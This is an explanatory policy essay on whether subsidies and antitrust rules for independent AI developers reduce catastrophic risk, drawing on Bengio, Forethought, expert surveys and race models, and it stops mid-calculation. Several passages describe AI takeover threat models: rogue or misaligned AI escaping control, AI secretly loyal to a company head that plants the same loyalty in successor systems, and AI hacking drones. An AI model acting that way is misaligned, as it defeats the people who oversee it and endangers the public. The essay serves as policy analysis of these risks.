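# Subsidies and competition rules for independent AI developers as a way to reduce catastrophic risk

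## What the proposal is and the terms needed to judge it

A small number of organisations train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and some researchers and policy groups want governments to keep that number from shrinking to one. Governments would fund additional developers through grants, cheap computing power and public contracts, and might run a laboratory of their own. They would also use competition law to stop the leading developers from buying their rivals or forcing them out of the market. The aim is to avoid a situation in which a single dominant developer could use its AI to seize power, or could lose control of it, and nobody else would have the means to notice or resist. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, has argued for several publicly supported laboratories. Opponents reply that every added competitor gives the others a reason to hurry and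 to cut back on safety.

Most writing on competition in AI has aims other than reducing catastrophic risk. In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Corrigan (2025) supports having many kinds of firms in the market mainly because they would keep American industry inventive and resilient. In *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman and Narechania worry about high prices, copied products, fragile supply chains and private power. The tools in both works also apply to the safety proposal, but the reasons apply only in part, because Corrigan counts faster invention as a gain and it may be a loss when the invention is dangerous.

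### Three catastrophic risks

Catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control over AI, or seizure of a state by a small group using AI. It depends most on frontier developers, the organisations that train models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Adding another frontier developer affects the risks of loss of control, misuse and seizure of power differently.

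In a loss of control, an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and people can no longer correct it or shut it down. Whether more developers help depends on how much damage one runaway system can do. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer has a 2 per cent chance of such a failure and that the failures are unrelated. The chance of at least one failure is then 2 per cent with one developer and 9.6 per cent with five. If a single failure is enough for catastrophe, the four extra developers raise the risk almost fivefold, even if competition doesn't make anyone rush. If the working systems could contain a broken one, catastrophe would require several failures at once, and the chance that all five fail is about 3 in a billion.

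That tiny figure holds only if the failures are unrelated. Systems that share data, methods or an underlying model tend to fail on the same input or in the same way, which engineers call correlated failure. Corrigan calls an industry in this condition a "digital monoculture" and thinks the American market for large language models already shows some signs of one, since a handful of rich companies spent years building ever-larger versions of the same thing.

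Having more developers most clearly raises the risk of misuse by outsiders. A criminal group or hostile state that wants help with a biological weapon needs to get it only from the least careful developer, and thieves have more places to break into. Some developers also release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Nobody can recall such a model, so one developer's decision to publish can defeat the precautions of all the others. More developers also bring a partly offsetting benefit, because a flaw in one product affects everyone when everyone depends on it. Corrigan gives the example of the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, an accident that disabled computers at airports, hospitals and government agencies at the same time.

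The proposal is strongest as a protection against a seizure of power by whoever controls the AI, whether the head of a company, a faction inside it or a government. Such a takeover needs a lead over other developers, and rivals with systems nearly as capable could expose it or fight it. Sitaraman and Narechania come close to this argument when they warn that economic power often turns into political power, though they mean lobbying and influence over information, not a coup. The protection also depends on the rivals answering to different people, because several laboratories that one government can commandeer are no check on that government.

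### Independence

The proposal needs developers to be independent, so counting them is a poor way to judge it. A developer is independent to the degree that it does not share an owner, computing supplier, controlling government or base model (the general-purpose model on which a developer builds its own) with its rivals. A shared owner or government can give two developers the same order, and a shared computing supplier can cut both off or favour one. Two developers that build on the same base model both inherit its faults.

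The large cloud companies, or "hyperscalers", make the owner and supplier tests hard to apply. According to CERRE's *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025), a hyperscaler may simultaneously rent computing power to AI developers, resell the developers' models, invest in the developers, build competing models, and use AI throughout its own services.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is an example of a start-up financed by its cloud supplier. In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in it, in cash and cloud credits. In return, according to Corrigan, OpenAI made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider, gave it an exclusive licence to use OpenAI's models in its products, and promised it 75 per cent of profits until it had recouped the investment and 49 per cent after that. On those original terms, OpenAI fails the supplier test. It partly fails the ownership test, because a claim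 on profits gives Microsoft considerable leverage but not control. It passes the base-model test because it trained its own models, which Microsoft then built on. Both companies are subject to the United States government. A simple count would treat them as two developers, but for the purpose of resisting a seizure of power they count as somewhere between one and two.

A national laboratory might adapt a foreign open-weight model. Corrigan explains that this is tempting because it lets the laboratory skip pre-training, the expensive phase in which a model gains its general knowledge from vast amounts of data and computing power. It then only has to fine-tune the model, specialising it on smaller datasets at far lower cost. The laboratory has its own owner and its own government. It passes the supplier test if it runs on public machines and fails if it rents machines from the same cloud company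 as everyone else. It fails on the base model, and fine-tuning is not guaranteed to remove faults the foreign developer left behind. The foreign developer cannot take back a model it has published, but if it does not publish the next version, the laboratory falls behind the frontier.

A government worried about coups should prefer to fund the laboratory, provided the laboratory can keep up, because it would be separately controlled even though its model is much the same. The start-up adds a different model, so it is more useful to a government worried about correlated failure, even though control over it is partly shared.

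No developer passes every test completely. If the supplier test included chips, nearly all developers would fail it, because Nvidia had between 80 and 95 per cent of the market for AI processors in 2023, according to Sitaraman and Narechania. Dependence on common suppliers can also help regulators. Sitaraman and Narechania suggest licensing rules that would require cloud providers to know who their customers are, as banks must. A regulator can enforce a safety rule through three cloud companies more easily than through thirty owners of data centres, so a policy that frees developers from common suppliers gives up some of that control.

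### Concentration, and a worked example

Concentration is how much of an industry's output or capacity a few firms hold. Competition authorities usually measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. The index runs from near zero, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly.

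A market of four developers with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent has an HHI of 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Suppose a government subsidises a fifth developer, which wins 10 per cent of the market by taking customers from the other four in proportion to their size. The original four then have shares of 36, 27, 18 and 9 per cent, and the HHI falls to 1,296 + 729 + 324 + 81 + 100 = 2,530. The same subsidy could also have other outcomes.

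| What happens | Shares (per cent) | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 3,000 |
| Entrant takes 10 points from all four in proportion | 36, 27, 18, 9, 10 | 2,530 |
| Entrant takes 10 points from the leader alone | 30, 30, 20, 10, 10 | 2,400 |
| Entrant drives out the smallest developer | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 3,000 |
| Entrant takes 10 points in proportion, then the leader buys it | 46, 27, 18, 9 | 3,250 |
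| Three entrants take 10 points each in proportion | 28, 21, 14, 7, 10, 10, 10 | 1,770 |

The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the Merger Guidelines it issued with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2023, defines a market as highly concentrated when its HHI exceeds 1,800. FTC chairman Ferguson kept the 2023 guidelines in use under the Trump administration in a memo to staff, *Merger Guidelines* (2025). The Global Legal Post's *Merger control under the second Trump administration* (2026) described them as still in use in July 2026, with revision possible.

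Both 3,000 and 2,530 are far above the 1,800 threshold. A single entrant that takes share from the four developers in proportion to their size can lower the HHI only to about 2,308, which happens when its own share is 23 per cent. A larger entrant would push the HHI back up. Getting below 1,800 takes three entrants with 10 per cent each. Even five developers of equal size would have an HHI of 2,000. A subsidy can therefore reduce concentration significantly and still leave the industry highly concentrated by the legal standard.

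The agencies chose the 1,800 threshold to flag mergers likely to harm competition, and it has no known relation to the chance of a catastrophe. The result also depends on whether market shares are measured by sales, computing power or capability. Sales are easy to count, but computing power and capability are more closely related to the risk, and a laboratory with 2 per cent of sales could own the most capable model in the world.

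### The levers

Governments have seven main ways to change how many developers there are and how much they depend on each other:

- Grants pay part of a developer's costs, so that an organisation without large revenues can enter the field or stay in it.
- Compute subsidies use public money or public machines to lower a developer's price for the processing power that trains and runs models.
- Procurement from several suppliers guarantees income to a weaker developer, because the government deliberately pays for a second source, a rival supplier that spares it from depending on one firm.
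- A public developer, a laboratory funded mainly by government with a mission other than profit, adds a competitor whose managers do not have to chase sales.
- Merger control lets authorities block a purchase that would remove a rival, or attach conditions to it.
- Interoperability and access rules make firms that hold a scarce input, such as cloud computing, serve rivals on equal terms and let customers move elsewhere without heavy cost.
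- Structural separation forbids a company to own two stages of the supply chain, so that a cloud provider, for instance, could not train models that compete with its customers' models.

Competition policy includes merger control, access rules, structural separation and antitrust enforcement against firms that abuse their position. The other levers involve spending, and Sitaraman and Narechania warn that subsidies and contracts for dominant firms extend their lead. Their example is the National AI Research Resource, an American plan to give researchers computing power. The proposals left open whether the government would build its own machines or buy time from the big cloud companies, and buying time would strengthen those companies' oligopoly. Sitaraman and Narechania see a similar problem in the American chip subsidy programme, where officials wanted at least two manufacturing clusters but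 did not commit to having two independent firms run them.

Merger control can stop concentration from rising but does little to reduce it. Under the American guidelines, the agencies presume that a merger is unlawful if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the HHI above 1,800 or gives the merged firm over 30 per cent of the market. The firms can rebut the presumption. A merger of firms with market shares of *a* and *b* per cent adds 2*ab* points to the HHI, so the leader's purchase of the subsidised entrant in the table would add 2 × 36 × 10 = 720 points. Without merger control, that purchase would leave the market more concentrated than it was before the subsidy.

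The European Commission's draft guidelines, as Mondaq's *A New Playbook for M&A in the EU* summarises them, would treat a combined share below 25 per cent as a sign that a merger is probably harmless. If the entrant merged with the smallest of its four rivals, the pair would hold 19 per cent and fall below that threshold. American agencies would presume that the same deal harms competition, since it adds 180 points to the concentration index. According to The Business Times' *Europe rewrites merger playbook in bid to rival US, China*, the Commission wants to give companies more room to justify size on grounds of investment, resilience and global competitiveness. That conflicts with the proposal, unless the result is a European frontier developer that would not otherwise exist.

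Structural separation is the strongest measure and the easiest to get wrong. AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests barring cloud companies from the market for foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others build on, and barring chip designers from investing in AI developers. But Corrigan names six American developers as leaders in foundation models, and three of them (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) are also the three largest cloud companies. If these three had to spin off their AI laboratories as independent firms, there would be as many developers as before and more of them would be independent, but if they closed the laboratories instead, only three of the six would remain. A ban on investment would also remove a main source of money for start-ups.

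### The chain of claims

The case for these policies as a safety measure needs four claims to hold together.

1. Concentration is dangerous. A world with one or two frontier developers must carry more catastrophic risk than a world with several, other things equal. This is most plausible for seizure of power and least for misuse.

2. The levers reduce concentration. They must do so among frontier developers that are in fact independent. Corrigan describes a market with a great variety of fine-tuned models resting on a few pre-trained ones, and a government could pay for a hundred more firms of the fine-tuning kind without altering who holds the most dangerous systems.

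3. The added danger from racing is smaller than the danger removed. A race is a contest in which arriving first pays, so that each developer gains by moving resources from safety to speed. Part of the danger that its speed creates falls on other people, and the developer ignores that part; economists would call it an externality, here a hazard externality. Corrigan tells how AT&T, while it had a telephone monopoly, invented the answering machine and kept it off the market for fear of hurting its own business. He counts this as a cost of monopoly. With a model that could help someone make a pathogen, a developer secure enough to hold it back is exactly what one would want. He also cites research in which competition first speeds up innovation and then, past some point, slows it, so even the direction of the effect may depend on how many rivals there already are.

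4. No cheaper measure does the same. The obvious alternative is a common rule, a limit on speed or a safety requirement that binds every developer at once. Sitaraman and Narechania include licensing among their tools, and a licence keeps unsafe firms out where a subsidy brings new firms in. Governments could also pay for safety directly: CSET's *AI System to Model Innovation* raises the possibility of subsidised safety tests, including simulated attacks, for smaller companies that lack the means. Rules and tests of this kind could reduce loss of control and misuse whatever the number of developers. They do much less about seizure of power when the government that writes the rules is the one attempting it.

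## The written case for several publicly supported developers, and the case against

Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, an essay for the *Journal of Democracy*, recommends regulation, research on safe AI, and research on countermeasures in case the other two fall short. His network of laboratories would work on the countermeasures. He expects some countries to have weak rules and some companies and armies to skimp on safety, so somebody may eventually build a "rogue AI", a powerful system that pursues harmful goals, whether or not a person chose them. People could not reliably outwit a rogue AI more intelligent than themselves, so somebody would have to build defensive AI that is at least as capable.

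He would give that job to a group of non-profit laboratories in several democracies. Governments would pay most of the costs but not run the laboratories. An umbrella organisation would coordinate the work and set safety standards, and might also pool computing power and some of the funding. The laboratories would share discoveries with one another but keep sensitive ones secret from everyone else, because publishing a defence helps attackers design around it. Their rules would forbid them from using AI for military or economic dominance.

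Bengio wants several laboratories partly because democracies can collapse. If the country with the most advanced AI turned authoritarian, the other members could balance its power with comparable systems. Having several laboratories would also help if one accidentally produced a rogue system, because the others would have well-behaved systems at least as capable. He also thinks research goes better when groups try different approaches in mild competition, and notes that only a few laboratories made the early advances in deep learning, the technique behind modern AI.

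The protection against accidents depends on laboratories sharing their discoveries. A laboratory that kept a major discovery to itself could pull far ahead, and if its system went rogue, the defenders would be weaker than the attacker. But sharing also reduces the variety that Bengio values, because laboratories that exchange methods for years will tend to build similar systems with the same flaws. The network could reduce this danger by sharing warnings and test results freely and training methods more sparingly, but some laboratories would then fall behind.

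The balance also works only if equal ability is enough for defence. It may be enough in computer security, where defenders can find and repair weaknesses first. But an engineered pathogen would kill people no matter how many good AIs existed, unless those AIs had already helped to prepare vaccines and detection systems.

### Why neither companies nor a single government

Bengio objects to for-profit laboratories partly because they hurry. He also argues that a company would keep its discoveries from its rivals because its investors expect rising revenue. If one company gained a large secret lead, it would become the single point of failure he wants to avoid. A company would also favour AI that acts on its own over AI that cannot, which he considers safer but which has far fewer commercial uses.

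Government funding creates a different conflict of interest, because a state could use the AI it funds to gain a military advantage, dominate other economies or suppress its political opponents. Bengio therefore wants several democracies to negotiate the funding and agree to rule out such uses. He is also wary of licensing, because if only a few laboratories are allowed to work on the most dangerous systems, whoever controls those laboratories may hold excessive power.

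A laboratory's charter is hard to enforce against a government that pays most of the laboratory's costs and has its computers on its territory, because that government can stop paying or seize the machines. Non-profit status may not last either. The essay *For true AI governance, we need to avoid a single point* cites OpenAI, which began as a non-profit, as a case where investors ended up with great influence. Funding from several governments helps if the laboratory could survive the loss of any one of them, but it doesn't prevent the host government from seizing the computers.

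The network would also add to the existing companies rather than replace them. Its laboratories would have less reason to rush because they would have no customers to win. They would still be under pressure to hurry, because they would have to stay close to the fastest company. Defensive AI is of little use if it is much weaker than a rogue AI. Companies might also speed up to stay ahead of a publicly funded rival.

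### Bengio's later position and the problem of money

Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, names three catastrophic risks: chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AI. He wants the world to manage advanced AI as a global public good. In slides for the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the European Union's financial system, he similarly argues that market forces and national competition cannot manage it alone. A network whose members share secrets with each other but not with outsiders is an attempt to guard against both weak and strong actors.

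The idea has been partly carried out. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit laboratory, in June 2025, and in September 2026 it announced C$300 million from two governments, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Canada is giving C$150 million and Germany €100 million, TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* reports. LawZero will spend the money on researchers, an office in Berlin and computing power in Canada. It is developing "Scientist AI", a system meant to monitor and restrain AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. LawZero has the legal form Bengio described in 2023 and the backing of more than one government. But it is only one laboratory, and a system that supervises other developers' agents does not give Canada or Germany a frontier model of their own.

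LawZero's grant is also tiny by the industry's standards. According to Brookings, five American companies will together spend more than $700 billion on capital investments in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. The grant is less than 0.05 per cent of that. Brookings concludes that no coalition of middle powers, meaning countries with substantial resources but far fewer than America or China, can match such spending dollar for dollar, and that scattered national projects in the low billions are unlikely to change much.

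Supporters of a joint effort argue that countries should pool their money and look for cheaper technical approaches. *Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, proposes this for the European Union and countries such as Britain, Canada, India and Japan. It reports that the United States and China host about 90 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity, and that in 2024 they released 73 cutting-edge models while all other countries released 13. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) calls for an "Airbus for AI", after the aircraft maker that European governments built up to compete with Boeing. Under this proposal, an international public-private laboratory would train a family of base models and give them away.

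These plans are mostly meant to avoid dependence on two superpowers, and they can conflict with Bengio's network. An Airbus for AI would add only one developer, even if many universities and firms built on its models. It would also publish those models, while Bengio wants the network to keep its capability advances secret. A government seeking independence could fund either plan, but the effects on misuse could be very different.

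### One Western project or several

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, published *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* in 2024. It considers what would happen if Western countries merged their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any mental work as well as people can. Its authors call it a rough research note. It compares one project with several on racing, concentration of power and information security.

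A merger would remove the race between Western companies, but Forethought thinks the gain may be modest. Teams inside one project can race each other, and regulation could slow separate companies without merging them. Competition also improves safety in some ways. Rivals examine each other's systems for faults, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. However, while customers notice when a chatbot gives bad answers, they cannot easily tell whether it would help a terrorist or deceive its developer.

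Combining Western computing power in a single project might give America a larger lead over China, which would leave time to pause at the dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own projects or trying harder to steal the American model. A single project could also be slow and bureaucratic, and pausing might be politically harder if the government had justified the merger by the need to beat China.

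Forethought finds a clearer difference on power. A single project would have no rival with the skill and motive to expose its abuses. It would have less reason to sell its best systems to the public, so everyone outside it would be weaker by comparison. It would also be closer to the American government, because a president can supervise one project more closely than five. Lawmakers could give the project internal checks and require it to let other companies sell access to its models, but a government can abandon such rules, whereas a company with competitors loses customers if it stops selling good products.

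Security is again an argument on both sides. A single project has fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them with, but it is also a more attractive target, so it may face heavier and earlier attacks. According to the paper, some weak points also grow with the number of employees and buildings, so a single project larger than all the separate ones combined could be easier to break into.

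Their best guess is that centralising would be "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, but they are very uncertain and say that nobody should be confident it would be good. Their conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, is under 10 per cent, which they say is lower than many others' estimates. Somebody who thinks the chance is 50 per cent could accept everything they write about coups and still prefer one careful project.

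The comparison also supports subsidies less than it seems to, because Forethought is arguing against merging companies that already exist. Adding a second developer gives the first its only rival, while adding a sixth gives each of the other five a fifth rival. The sixth may be worth subsidizing if the first five all depend on one government or one cloud supplier. If they are already independent, they provide most of the protection against a takeover without a sixth.

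The note also does not treat a monopoly as inevitable. It argues that if the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, two projects can split the revenue and both make money. If training costs each firm $100 billion and total revenue is $300 billion, two equal firms take in $150 billion each and need no help. If total revenue is $150 billion, each takes in $75 billion and loses $25 billion, so keeping both in business would take $50 billion in subsidies. A government therefore needs to know which case applies before it pays subsidies.

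Forethought suggests using access rules instead of public funding to keep the leading developer from extending its lead. The developer might have to sell cheap access to models close to its best, or sell rivals the weights (the trained parameters) of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. This would limit the lead without financing another expensive training run. It would also give more developers copies of powerful models, so buyers would need to follow strict security rules.

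### Coups and the case for several suppliers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains in more detail how a small group could seize a state. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate. AI that could replace them might openly obey one leader, or it might be secretly loyal to someone, such as a company head who orders one generation of AI systems to build the same hidden loyalty into the next. A few people might also keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for weapons design, hacking and political strategy.

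Having other developers helps most against exclusive access, because nobody has it if rivals have systems that are nearly as good. It helps somewhat against secret loyalties, since the other developers' experts could examine suspicious systems. It helps least against a head of state, who can demand obedience from every domestic supplier. According to the report, the risk of a coup is significantly higher with a single frontier project but still serious with several.

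Forethought advises governments to buy AI for critical systems, especially military ones, from several independent providers. Suppose an army buys its autonomous drones in equal numbers from three companies, and the head of one company has made his drones secretly loyal to himself. He would control a third of the drones, whereas the head of a sole supplier could have controlled all of them. That is an improvement, but it may not be enough to prevent a coup. Forethought also notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters stopped other forces from intervening, and that an AI skilled at hacking could take over drones that someone else built.

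The advice also works only if the suppliers use different base models, since a hidden loyalty in a shared one could pass to all of them. If there is no second supplier, the government may have to fund one first.

Timing is a more awkward problem. Forethought expects that once AI does AI research better than people, the leading project could advance much faster than its rivals. A subsidised laboratory a year behind might provide a useful check on the leader now but none after such an acceleration. Subsidies would therefore need to come early and keep the laboratory close to the leader, which would make them more expensive and give the leader more reason to race.

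### Antitrust and a research commons

Antitrust enforcement costs taxpayers less than subsidies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, recommended strong antitrust enforcement for the American government's AI Action Plan in 2025. It also asked for off-switches and a moratorium on systems that could escape human control. The combination makes sense because antitrust enforcement would keep power spread among developers, while the moratorium would stop them all from competing to build the most dangerous systems. Corrigan favours similar competition tools, but he wants them to promote innovation, which a moratorium would set back.

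Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, wants something closer to a public laboratory. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons, but he objects to a few private companies deciding, in the name of safety, who may work at the frontier. His example is an Anthropic policy that let one of its products silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company had assumed the decision was its to make.

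Konwinski proposes a research commons, an open institution where researchers from many organisations would share frontier-scale computing power, paid for with public and philanthropic money. He argues that this would improve safety because science corrects errors when many people can look for them, as happened in medicine and aviation. The argument is plausible for finding flaws, and it is a better reason for public computing than the hope of matching private companies. Konwinski concedes that the commons could not match the budgets of the largest laboratories, but he hopes that limited resources will push its researchers towards methods the richer laboratories overlook.

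If Konwinski is right about the budgets, the commons would be a poor defence against a coup. Its researchers could detect a dangerous system and tell the public if they had access to it, but they would have nothing of equal strength to oppose it with. He also compares AI to the internet, which grew because engineers kept its protocols open. But a protocol costs almost nothing to copy, and he puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions. Keeping AI research open would therefore take permanent funding as well as good decisions.

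### The case against adding developers

Each additional frontier project is another chance that someone builds a catastrophic system, however careful the others are. Bengio answers that the other projects' AI would contain a dangerous system, which may be true for slow or clumsy failures but false for fast ones. The objection is therefore weaker against a project that adds real defensive ability than against one that copies what existing developers already do.

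A publicly funded project may have better people and rules than the average company, which would lower the average chance of an accident per project. But if the companies carry on as before, the project still adds a small risk to theirs. It lowers the total risk only if it also changes what the companies do, for example by hiring away their staff, showing that a safer method works, or giving regulators an expert opinion they can trust.

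More sites are also harder to secure and inspect. Forethought replies that the American government could provide or require strong security at several projects, though its authors admit they are not security experts. This reply is more convincing for rich companies than for subsidised ones, which have the least money to spare for guards, secure hardware and staff vetting. A government could make security a condition of the grant and pay for it, but the grant would then have to be larger and the laboratory would depend more on that government.

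*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on AI risk, describes a way to spread power without necessarily adding rival developers. A private company, or a small number of them, would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy shares. The host government would regulate the company. Foreign investors would share in the profits and have some say, so they would have less reason to start a competing project.

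Bostrom's model of wide share ownership addresses the complaint that only a few people will get rich from AI far better than it addresses the fear of a coup, because shares spread wealth more than control. A million small shareholders cannot inspect an AI model for hidden loyalties, and the more of them there are, the harder it is for them to act together against the managers. The host government could still seize the company's computers, whoever owned the shares. Shareholders also want returns, so wide ownership does not remove the pressure to release products early.

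Alternatively, countries could gain influence through rules. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports on a meeting in Ottawa about the International AI Safety Report, a review that Bengio oversees. Participants suggested that middle powers could set up an influential new authority over AI companies. But the article also quotes a remark that nothing would happen if Canada's prime minister called for a pause, which is a serious argument for having a laboratory. The University of Oxford's description of a proposed multinational AI project presents joint action by mid-sized economies as a way to become a strong third voice beside America and China. A country with a capable laboratory has something to offer in negotiations over common rules, but it also has an industry to protect and may become less willing to accept those rules.

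### How experts rate the two dangers

The debate would be easier to settle if one danger were clearly larger than the other. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked a panel of 272 experts from 37 countries about both. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three rounds.

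The experts rated 24 risks, each rating only those within their own expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", nobody adds new measures against AI risks, and in "pragmatic mitigations", governments and organisations take cost-effective ones. The study defined "competitive dynamics" as a race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, and "power centralization" as AI-driven concentration of power and resources that leads to an unfair distribution of benefits.

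| | Power centralisation | Competitive dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Average severity, business as usual (1 to 5) | 3.47 | 3.49 |
| Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual | 18.0% | 16.6% |
| 95% confidence interval for that chance | 12.1–24.8% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Chance of catastrophic harm with pragmatic mitigations | 11% | 7% |

Under business as usual, the two risks are practically tied, and their confidence intervals overlap almost entirely. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5 per cent included power centralisation, making it the second most common choice. Competitive dynamics was not among the five most common.

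In the experts' estimates, mitigation lowers the chance of catastrophe from racing by about 10 percentage points, and the chance from concentrated power by only 7. Saeri and colleagues caution that larger falls may simply reflect higher starting points, but the chance from concentrated power started slightly higher and fell less, so starting points cannot explain this difference. The experts may think that ordinary regulation can slow a race more easily than it can disperse power. If so, the ratings give some support to combining common rules against racing with separate measures against concentration.

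A gap of a few points is weak evidence for that. The two groups of raters were not the same people, and the researchers described the mitigations in a single sentence, so each expert could imagine a different package. Some may have included antitrust enforcement.

"Catastrophic" is also broader here than in most arguments about AI takeover. It covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to rights and democracy. An expert who feared a coup and one who feared extreme inequality could give power centralisation the same score, but only the first would have a reason to want rival frontier developers. The panellists were risk specialists, some of them self-nominated, and the researchers acknowledge that such people may be more worried than other experts and less accurate than practised forecasters.

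The study did not cover which remedies would work. An expert can rate both dangers as grave and still believe that a sixth developer would reduce one by a tenth and double the other. To learn how experts think the number of developers affects each risk, researchers would have to ask the same people to estimate both risks with two frontier developers and again with six.

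## Models of AI races: what happens when a developer is added

The expert panel left open how the danger changes when only the number of developers changes, and formal models can be used to study this question. In a typical race model, several players each decide how much safety to give up for speed. The player that finishes first gets a prize, or at least a better chance of one, but if there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize. The modeller looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player would gain by changing only its own choice, then adds a player and solves the model again. Nobody has measured most of the quantities in these models, so they are more useful for finding out which assumptions matter than for predicting the risk.

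### Teams that cut corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple model of a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing one.

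When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners. When μ is small, a weak team can win by being reckless. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level slightly, its chance of winning rises by an amount that does not depend on the number of rivals. The resulting increase in the risk of disaster is smaller when there are more rivals, because a team's safety level matters only if that team wins, and each of n equal teams wins one time in n. Adding teams therefore gives each one less reason to be careful. In equilibrium, every team chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or 1 if that fraction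 is greater than 1. If μ and e both equal 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five.

This formula multiplies the number of teams by their enmity, so four teams with an enmity of 0.5 are just as dangerous as two teams with an enmity of 1. By that logic, a publicly funded laboratory that shares its aims and discoveries with others, as in Bengio's network, adds less danger than a national champion created to beat a foreign rival.

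Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know their own capability and teams that know everybody's. For an enmity of 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 6 | 5 teams, μ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

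A race is safest when teams don't know how capable any of them are. If they do know, the leader takes risks when the runner-up is close behind, and a close runner-up is more likely when there are more teams.

The middle row, where teams know only their own capability, is the exception. In this case only weak teams gamble. If μ is large, adding teams makes a strong, careful team more likely to win, so the risk falls from 2.1 to 0.5 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that this would often justify splitting a team in two, because the halves would have to forget what they knew about each other. AI developers today can test each other's released models but not the newest internal ones, so they fall somewhere between the middle and bottom rows.

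### Gan's model of the takeoff period

The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the race over time. His labs compete during a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. It spends 5 per cent on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab, meaning a loss of control over misaligned AI, destroys the value of every lab.

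When labs slow down, they spend more months with hazardous systems, but they also know more about safety when they reach each new level of capability. Gan adds up the hazard over the whole period, so that a total of 0.12 corresponds to an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe and a total of 1.39 to a 75 per cent chance. At racing speed in his main scenario, one more month of delay lowers the total by about 0.108 through extra safety knowledge and raises it by about 0.026 through longer exposure. The net reduction is about 0.082, which Gan describes as a little over 8 per cent.

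A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month cuts the industry's total hazard, with every lab slowing equally, by at least this much:

Nr + κ(N − 1)Π / (Π + NB)

- N is the number of labs.
- r is the monthly discount rate, which is what a lab loses simply because its rewards come a month later.
- Π is the value of the prize, commercial leadership, which only one lab wins.
- B is what each lab is worth if there is no catastrophe, whether or not it wins the prize.
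- κ measures how much arriving early helps a lab to win. Each month of lead multiplies its odds against a rival by e^κ, where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718.

Gan sets κ at 7.5 per cent a month, so a year's lead multiplies a lab's odds by about 2.5. A lab one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other would have a 55 per cent chance of winning the prize.

The formula comes from comparing what one lab gains and loses by arriving a month sooner. It gains r, plus a better chance of the prize, which is worth κ × (N − 1)/N × Π/(Π + NB). It loses safety, but it produces only 1/N of the industry's hazard, so the formula multiplies the gain by N. If one of three labs waits a month, for example, it removes only a third of the hazard that all three could remove by waiting together, and it bears the whole delay itself.

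Multiplying by N adds the hazard externality to the formula. Under a common rule, all the labs wait together, so each month of delay brings the full reduction in hazard. No lab falls behind by waiting, and one of them still wins the prize. The labs would then accept any month of delay that cut the hazard by more than r alone.

With r at 0.25 per cent and a prize worth three times B, the hurdle works out as follows:

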